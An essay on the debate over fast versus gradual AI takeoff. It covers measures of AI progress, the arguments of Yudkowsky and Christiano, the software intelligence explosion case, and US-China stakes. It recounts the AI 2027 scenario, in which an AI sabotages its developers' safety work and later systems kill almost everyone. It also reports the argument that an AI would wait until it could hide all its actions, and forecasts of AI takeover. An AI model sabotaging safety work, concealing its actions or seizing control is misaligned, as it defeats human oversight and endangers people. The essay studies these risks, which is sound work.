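# Fast versus gradual AI takeoff and the race between the United States and China

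## What "takeoff" means and how AI progress is measured

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers who expect such a period disagree about how fast it will be. Some think years of progress will happen in months, while others expect a change gradual enough for governments and rival laboratories to keep up. The disagreement matters for foreign policy because the United States and China are both building advanced AI, and the value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI improves.

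The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage with that condition, along with Good's forecast that the machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date but closer on the design, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and today's leading systems are large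 artificial neural networks.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second, which is better at AI research and creates a third, and so on. In practice, one round of this loop involves an AI helping to find a better training method, a laboratory using that method to train a successor, and the successor working on the next method. The generation time is how long one round takes. The whole process is called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord uses broadly to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a narrower term for a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

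"Unquestionably" was too strong. Even if a machine can design a better machine, we can't infer how long the design will take, or whether the next improvement will be larger or smaller than the last. Most of the modern dispute is about these two questions.

### Four questions in one word

People who argue about takeoff are often answering different questions. The simplest is how long it will take. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, his categories were slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Hardly anyone in the current debate uses "slow" that way. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in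 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His answer, as summarised by the blog Astral Codex Ten, was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but many people in the debate have called it slow. A claim about takeoff speed therefore means little unless its author gives a starting point, an end point and a number of months.

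Progress can be smooth and still fast. A capability that doubles every month grows by a little over 2% a day, with no visible jump, yet after a year it is about 4,000 times its starting level. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where neighbouring points barely differ in height but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can.) If the best score in some field has doubled every year and a new system quadruples it overnight, that is a two-year discontinuity.

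A technology that improves smoothly can still have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sharp takeoff, gave the example of the first nuclear reactor. He noted that an almost-critical pile existed only about an hour before the critical one, and that earlier experimental systems had produced little net power.

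Fast and slow takeoffs differ in how much AI changes the economy before it becomes superhuman. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes roughly 19% growth a year, which is far outside modern experience, and doubling in one year takes 100%. History mostly fits the pattern Christiano expects. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

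Yudkowsky expects the test to fail. On his main view, growth stays near 5% a year until a superhuman AI abruptly ends that pattern, because rules and habits keep weaker AI from having much effect. His example is that designing a vaccine faster does little good when bureaucracy takes up most of the time. He has a point about the measure, even if his forecast is wrong. World output depends on how widely people adopt AI as well as on how capable it is, so an economy that stayed on trend would not show that AI was weak at the time.

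Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure technological progress more directly. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, very little happens at first, while AI improves itself for some months, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first also automate the physical side of its own production, the chips and the factories, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics think automated research would make progress only modestly faster, or merely keep it from stalling.

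The last of the four questions is how far AI pulls away from humans who are using AI. People learn from what AI systems produce, and they can use one system to check another or to draft rules for it. If this helps people keep up, a year of progress that would look explosive today might be manageable for those who live through it, because they would have far better tools. If the progress happens inside one laboratory, among systems that outsiders cannot use, outsiders would fall behind as fast as those systems improve. Ord gives a reason to doubt that people would keep up, arguing that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. Capability would then advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company and public understanding.

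### Why a slow takeoff can mean more AI, earlier

The word "slow" has caused much confusion, because people who expect a slow takeoff often expect AI to matter sooner. Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2035 in two imagined worlds. In the gradual, or "slow", world, AI does a third of all research by 2032 and most of it by 2034. In the sharp world, it remains a minor tool until a breakthrough in the final months. At every date before 2035, the gradual world has more powerful AI. Christiano made this point when he wrote that slow takeoff implies "a larger impact on the world, sooner", and Astral Codex Ten makes the same observation.

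Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. The example works only by looking backwards from a fixed date for superhuman AI, and that date is in dispute. Someone who expects gradual progress may also expect it to finish later, in which case the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top well after it. Cotra agrees that slower takeoffs probably go with later dates. In *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, the LessWrong writer Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because AI would start contributing to AI research early. These arguments don't settle the date, but they are strong reasons to replace "slow" with a word like "smooth" or "gradual", as Raemon urges.

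In this literature, timelines are forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, and takeoff is how fast things change after it. Long timelines can go with a fast takeoff, and short timelines with a slow one. One commenter under Raemon's post imagined that transformative AI needs a training run of 3×10^33 operations and superintelligence one of 10^34. Both are far beyond what is possible today, so timelines would be long, but the second run is only about three times the size of the first and could follow within a year. Progress would come late but be both smooth and fast. Cotra describes the opposite combination, which she thinks is common among people who worry little about AI. They expect AGI within a few years and then a very long wait before it transforms the physical world. She adds that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder sort of AGI in mind, which makes their takeoffs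 look longer than they are.

### Compute, efficiency and scores

One way to measure the speed of AI progress is by compute, the processing power that laboratories use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Compute is usually counted in arithmetic operations. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, the American laboratory where he is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

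Researchers find better methods and better data each year, so the same number of training operations produces a more capable model. This gain is called algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that trains with three times as many operations as last year, using methods six times as efficient, has raised its effective compute eighteenfold.

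*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests slower progress than the sixfold figure. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations each. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than a doubling a year. Both results can be right, since small models built from public recipes may well improve more slowly than the leading laboratories' own models. The split between data and design matters for takeoff because an AI that writes excellent training code does not automatically supply better training data.

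Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work. A programmer who finishes in four hours what used to take eight has an uplift of two, though the laboratory as a whole may gain much less if its experiments run no faster. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks time horizons. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

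Another measure, pretraining loss, has recently become prominent. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan considers loss useful for research, for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and write code. Those gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss and reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

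Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up also vary by measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 OpenAI models and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that ability is improving seven times faster, because a small fall in loss might bring a large gain in usefulness or hardly any. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. An acceleration that appears on several measures is better evidence than a steep rise on one.

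### Where AI stands, and why the speed matters to two countries

As of December 2026, the loop that Good described is partly running. AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves", according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This already counts as recursive self-improvement on Ord's broad definition, but it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion will follow. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Kaplan writes that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided, given the uncertainties about alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

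Outsiders have trouble checking how strong the loop is. METR's staff had unusual access when preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

Anthropic's concern about helping competitors also applies between countries. If one country leads another by six months, then at the present pace the follower is working with AI that is half a year out of date. If AI research ran ten times faster, the leader would make five years' worth of progress, at today's rate, before the follower reached the leader's starting point. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen gaps in this way and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cotra goes further, saying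 that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country probably gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on every rival. In a gradual takeoff, the same six-month lead might bring better products and some military edge, and the rival would have time to match both.

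## The case for a sharp transition

There are two main arguments for expecting a sharp transition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the older one in a 2008 debate, thinks AI will cross some threshold of generality and then very quickly far surpass humans. The newer argument is that AI will take over more and more of the work of improving AI, speeding up the research until years of progress happen in months. This wouldn't require a threshold or any single leap.

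### Chimpanzees, humans and thresholds

Yudkowsky's main evidence is how much more humans can do than chimpanzees. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships.

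In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to the generality of human intelligence. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same kind of brain later mastered metallurgy and nuclear physics. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have opened up a huge number of fields at once. Yudkowsky concludes that AI developers could come across a similar change.

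Alexander estimates how long a sharp transition would take if AI progress followed the same proportions as evolution. The step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. He admits that the comparison is forced.

A leap like this doesn't need a large cause. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can release more neutrons, and the average number released determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. Yudkowsky compares an average of 0.999 with one of 1.001. If each pile starts with a thousand neutrons, then after 10,000 rounds the first will almost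 certainly have none left, while the second will have about 22 million. The only difference is that the second pile has a little more uranium. In the same way, an AI whose improvements fade out and one whose improvements compound might get nearly the same score on a benchmark.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a technology with 95% of another's ingredients should have at least a tenth of its effect. He says no forerunner with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled even a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. A working AI could also grow in ways a brain can't, since its owner could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

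Christiano replies that chimpanzees had little use for science or technology, so natural selection did not favor the simple changes that would have made them good at either. When some of these changes eventually arose by chance, the gains came quickly because such easy improvements had been available for so long. AI companies constantly look for useful changes, so they would probably find the easy ones while their systems were still weak. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but only because it had been oddly careless before.

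Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" for AI, because developers are aiming for generality. But he thinks the human case proves that very general designs exist, and he sees no reason why developers must first find a half-general one that transforms the economy for several years.

Alexander came to think the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight, and that seems right. It rests on one case, produced by a process very unlike AI training, so it shows that a jump is possible but not that it's likely. Events since 2021 also count against it somewhat, because AI systems have become much more broadly useful without becoming general at any one moment. Yudkowsky could answer that the real threshold still lies ahead, and nothing so far rules this out. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

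### How better software could be enough

Yudkowsky also argues for a sharp transition without assuming a threshold. Engineers used to double the density of transistors about every 18 months. Suppose those engineers were minds that ran a million times faster than ours and could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months for the next doubling, because the old pace depended on how much intelligence was working on the problem.

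The newer case applies this reasoning to AI research, with less extreme numbers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is its fullest recent statement. The view is no longer confined to outsiders, since the paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

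The transition starts with AI doing more of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate this research before most other work because it happens almost entirely on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. In 2023, AI could complete research tasks that take a human expert seconds. It can now complete some that take hours or days.

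Once AI reaches the level of an expert researcher, one company could run millions of copies. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ today. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, including those that now serve customers.

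These researchers then build better and cheaper AI researchers. The price of reaching a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task. If better software alone kept up that pace, the same chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But some of the fall in price came from better chips, so software alone would lower the price more slowly.

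The last step makes the loop fast because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Better chip designs take longer to use because they require factories and data centres that take years to build. This is why the newer argument is mainly about software.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, the pace of progress could rise to ten times today's rate in about a year and a half. In their calculation, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. The result depends on the returns to research effort staying well above 1 and on no other bottleneck slowing progress.

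The authors concede a good deal. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they name several things that could slow the process:

- New ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.
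- Some tasks may resist automation, and nobody has good data on which ones.
- Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

They also warn that their equations come from industries that grew by a few percent a year and may not hold when growth is much faster. When they wrote, AI had not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" consistent with the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

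One supporting argument for a sharp transition is weaker than it looks. It holds that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so adding researchers could have a similarly large effect in the other direction. But adding researchers could help much less than losing them would hurt, because the new researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips. How much they would achieve depends on how well they could use those chips.

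### *AI 2027*, a worked example

The best-known attempt to describe the process step by step is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems get steadily better at AI research. At each stage, *AI 2027* gives an estimate of how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms. Total progress speeds up by only about half as much, because roughly half of it normally comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

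| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps human researchers, mainly with code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Teams of Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best humans at every part of AI research | 25 |
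| September 2027 | A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 is vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | AI far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The last two speed-ups come from a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), *Takeoff Forecast*, which explains how the authors arrived at their numbers.

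By March 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, all working at thirty times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about a hundred times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. The gains come from using chips more carefully. For example, AI coders can catch a bug before it ruins an experiment or stop a run once the answer is clear.

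Most of the later acceleration comes from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right lessons from them. In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that a company with unlimited coding labour would soon run short of chips, but could learn more from each experiment if it had better taste. He and Kokotajlo surveyed eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher rather than its median one. If the human range is that wide and AI can go well beyond the top of it, research could keep speeding up without more chips.

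To turn speed-ups into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each stage would take humans alone, with no increase in training compute. Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take about 4 years, unless the coder already had the missing skills. Reaching an AI vastly better than the best human researchers would take another 19 years, and superintelligence another 95. They then let the speed-up rise through each stage, which shortened the three periods to about 4 months, 4 months and 2 months. Their median for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was roughly a year.

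These numbers are mostly educated guesses, as the authors say. One method estimated a speed-up of 417 from a superhuman AI researcher, which they set aside because it felt too high. They chose 25 after two survey-based methods gave similar answers. Their 80% range for the final 95 years of human work ran from 2.4 years to a million. Lifland told Filan that their original model exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full coding automation about three to five years later than the original model did.

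In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August its leading company is only two months behind OpenBrain. Researchers at OpenBrain then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. In the race ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the AI systems that follow eventually kill almost everyone. *AI 2027* also has an ending in which OpenBrain slows down for a few months and humans stay in control, though Lifland says the people in that version could not be very confident of success.

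### What a sharp transition would look like

According to the software argument, once AI does nearly all the research, AI progress could keep accelerating even if chips stopped improving and companies stopped buying more of them, with each gain in efficiency arriving sooner than the last. People who expect a gradual takeoff would normally predict a slowdown in that case.

It also predicts that superhuman AI could arrive before much else has changed. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". In his scenario, new factories and mass automation come later.

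The public might not see the most capable systems. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their chips to speed up their research. Models that anyone can download would be no check on the leader if they were a year behind and the explosion took a year. Lifland thinks a close race between companies would probably narrow the gap between what they have and what they release. If takeoff were gradual, rivals and regulators would have time to work with systems almost as capable as the best.

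The two versions of the sharp view differ on how much warning there would be. Yudkowsky expects very little, partly because an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions would do better to wait until it could hide them all. In the software version, researchers at the leading company would notice their work speeding up for months beforehand. Outsiders would know only if the company told them, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated and how fast their algorithms are improving.

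## The case for gradual change

"Gradual takeoff" covers two very different views. Paul Christiano thinks AI progress will be smooth, with each system only somewhat better than the last, but may still be very fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions need that long to put a new technology to use. Christiano now thinks AI could escape human control within a year, while Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic policies based on that fear could do more harm than good.

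### The slightly worse machine

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would be gradual. Ten years later, Christiano also argued for gradual progress in a post called *Takeoff Speeds*, which revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano starts from the premises that a crude version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, and that a crude version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact as a good one.

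Suppose a laboratory builds an AI in 2030 that makes AI research ten times faster. An AI that makes research five times faster is easier to build, so someone should have built one earlier, and one that doubles the pace should have come earlier still. These weaker AIs would already have made a lot of money and sped up research by the time the tenfold one arrived.

The argument depends on many capable people already trying to improve AI, because big, easy improvements accumulate only where nobody is looking for them. Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee analogy depends on the same condition.

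Christiano answered several arguments for a jump in much the same way, by arguing that a weaker version should come first. An AI that improves itself slowly should come before one that improves itself quickly. If a company could get a leap in ability by training the same design on far more chips, someone would first have trained it on somewhat more chips. He also saw no reason to believe that general intelligence depends on a single missing ingredient. Other gradualists add that people have always used their output to pay for better technology, which then raised output, and that AI that improves AI is a powerful new case of this feedback loop.

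A single discovery could still break the pattern. Some methods need impractical amounts of computation as a problem grows, and occasionally a new method removes that obstacle all at once. If the last missing piece of automated research is such a method, and the chips are already in place, then the slightly worse machine before it would have been nearly useless. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, made a similar point in 2021. A long record of small innovations can't rule out the existence of such a method.

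### How often technologies jump

Christiano thinks the historical record supports gradual change, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts searched more widely, through the histories of dozens of technologies, and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Such large jumps are rare among the many improvements that engineers have made. The search can't show exactly how rare, because the researchers looked for cases where a jump seemed likely.

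Christiano's test for the whole economy is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He made the same prediction for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The test is easier to pass than it sounds. An economy that doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one would pass, even though its growth is accelerating very quickly. It would fail only if it went directly from a doubling that took more than four years to one that took a single year.

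Even the software-driven explosion that Chan and colleagues calculate would easily pass Christiano's test for smoothness if we applied it to software quality instead of world output, because its doubling times shorten only gradually.

The ancient exceptions that AI Impacts found deserve little weight either way, because the researchers took their figures from Wikipedia and nobody knows world output in 4000 BC with any precision. The record since then is better evidence, but it includes nothing much like a machine that can do research.

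Christiano never claimed certainty, and he put 10–20% even on the more extreme kind of jump that Yudkowsky imagines.

### What the 2021 exchange settled

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 exchange looking for a prediction they disagreed on. This was hard because both expected several more years of fairly ordinary progress. They disagreed more about past events. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo had been. Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, and said that if this was true, it flatly contradicted Christiano's view.

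Cases like these rarely settle the question, because whether a result counts as a jump depends on the measure and how much effort had already gone into improving it. A program may leap ahead on a measure that few people cared about, but Christiano's argument is about things that many people are trying to improve.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a forecast on which they differed. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it counts modestly in his favor. It shows that AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, but not that it improved in a jump.

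Christiano later offered a calculation that favoured a gradual takeoff. It assumes that people who expect a sharp takeoff think AI's yearly revenue will peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before the economy takes off, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion would rule out two of the six steps, which held a third of the probability, so the odds should then shift towards a gradual takeoff by a factor of one and a half. At $100 billion the factor would be three.

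Some people who expect a sharp takeoff reject the calculation because they never made that prediction. They think truly general AI will work differently from today's models, so we can learn little about it from their revenue. That is a fair defence, but if no amount of success by weaker AI could count against the sharp view, then the view implies very little about the years before takeoff, which are the only years in which anyone can check it.

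### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to quantify a smooth takeoff. In the model, the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute developers need to get from AI that can do 20% of human work to AI that can do all of it. It also depends on how fast effective compute grows as companies spend more, chips improve and researchers find better methods.

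Suppose the gap in effective compute is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing the gap takes four years. But AI that does a fifth of all work can already help with chips and software, and it attracts more investment, so growth speeds up and the gap closes sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that it would take about three years and thought "slow takeoff" was a misnomer.

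The estimate is mainly of historical interest because companies have learned a great deal about training AI since 2023. The lasting result is that a model of AI progress with no sudden jumps can still produce a transition from partial automation to superhuman AI in less than four years.

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and explained why in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). OpenAI had predicted that it might fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own guess ranged from several months to several years. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought the feedback loop after full automation might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of compute. Six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since 2017,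 when the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared.

In September, he put the risk of losing control to AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November he was more worried. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He had opened a series of public lectures in Toronto that month by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as comparing the risk to a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 15% from September, which allowed for the chance of a slowdown.

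Mathematics helped change the OpenAI board member's mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute.

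This evidence doesn't fit his 2018 argument well. AI's skill at proving theorems may well have risen smoothly, but a system slightly too weak for an open problem produces no theorem, or needs so much help that a mathematician might as well do the work. Once the skill passed the level that many open problems required, the results arrived together. So the premise that a crude version has almost as big an impact as a better one seems to have failed in the field that alarmed him. If AI research contains many problems like that, progress inside a laboratory could look abrupt even though no single model was much better than the one before.

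His forecast is also hard to reconcile with his own test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one. Output is now growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a single year soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling to come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his definition. It would be slow only if economic growth lagged several years behind the technology, perhaps because factories and power stations take so long to build. Christiano hasn't contradicted himself, since he always allowed for a fast takeoff, which is more likely the sooner superhuman AI comes. But his gradualism now offers little reassurance to people who cite him as the leading gradualist.

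Several observations would count against smooth progress:

- One company's new model moves years ahead of the trend on many measures at once, without a matching rise in spending or effort.
- A company with a single new idea pulls far ahead of rivals who have similar chips and staff.
- Superhuman AI arrives while weaker AI still has little effect on research or the economy.

Fast progress alone wouldn't be enough, however steep the curve.

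### Is a smooth takeoff safer?

Many people hoped for gradual progress because it seemed safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once wrote that many at the company thought the safest path was for AGI to come soon but take off slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning, though its authors don't fully accept it. Researchers would use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This works better when the generations are close together in ability, even if they follow one another quickly. But governments need time to notice a problem, argue about it and pass a law, and smooth progress alone doesn't give them that time.

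The same reasoning suggests that delay is sometimes risky. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep getting cheaper, the first company to start again could make a big leap. People call this unused computing power an overhang. One reader answered that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. That seems largely right, but companies do choose how aggressively to develop it.

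Christiano now wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He told Patel he thought this would take at least some months and possibly a year. Without that security, a rival could steal a company's methods and race ahead if the company slowed down because its AI was becoming dangerous. The worry about an overhang applies here too, since companies would probably go on buying chips during the pause. But if their methods were stolen, they would lose the chance to slow down later, when it might matter most.

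A gradual takeoff has its own danger. If many companies reach superhuman AI at about the same time, some will probably build systems that don't do what people intend, and the safe systems will have to compete with them. If one AI suddenly outstripped all the others, its makers would only have to make that system safe.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) disagree with nearly everyone mentioned so far about what a powerful AI could do once it exists. They call AI normal because they expect it to spread at the pace of technologies like electricity and the internet, and because they think people can remain in control of it. A normal technology can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did.

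*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides for a talk. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Much later, people change how they live and work to suit the technology, perhaps by having software made for each person's needs.

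Different things limit the speed of each stage. Inventors have to run experiments, and they can learn some things only from using AI in the world. Product makers have to make AI reliable. An AI that books the right flight nine times out of ten would impress researchers, but few travellers would trust it with their money. Hospitals and courts move more slowly still, because mistakes there can ruin lives and the law holds someone responsible. Organisations are often the slowest to change. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and their work around many small motors.

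Faster invention does little to shorten such a process. If a capability takes two years to invent and twenty to spread, halving the invention time cuts the total from twenty-two years to twenty-one. This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the job doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

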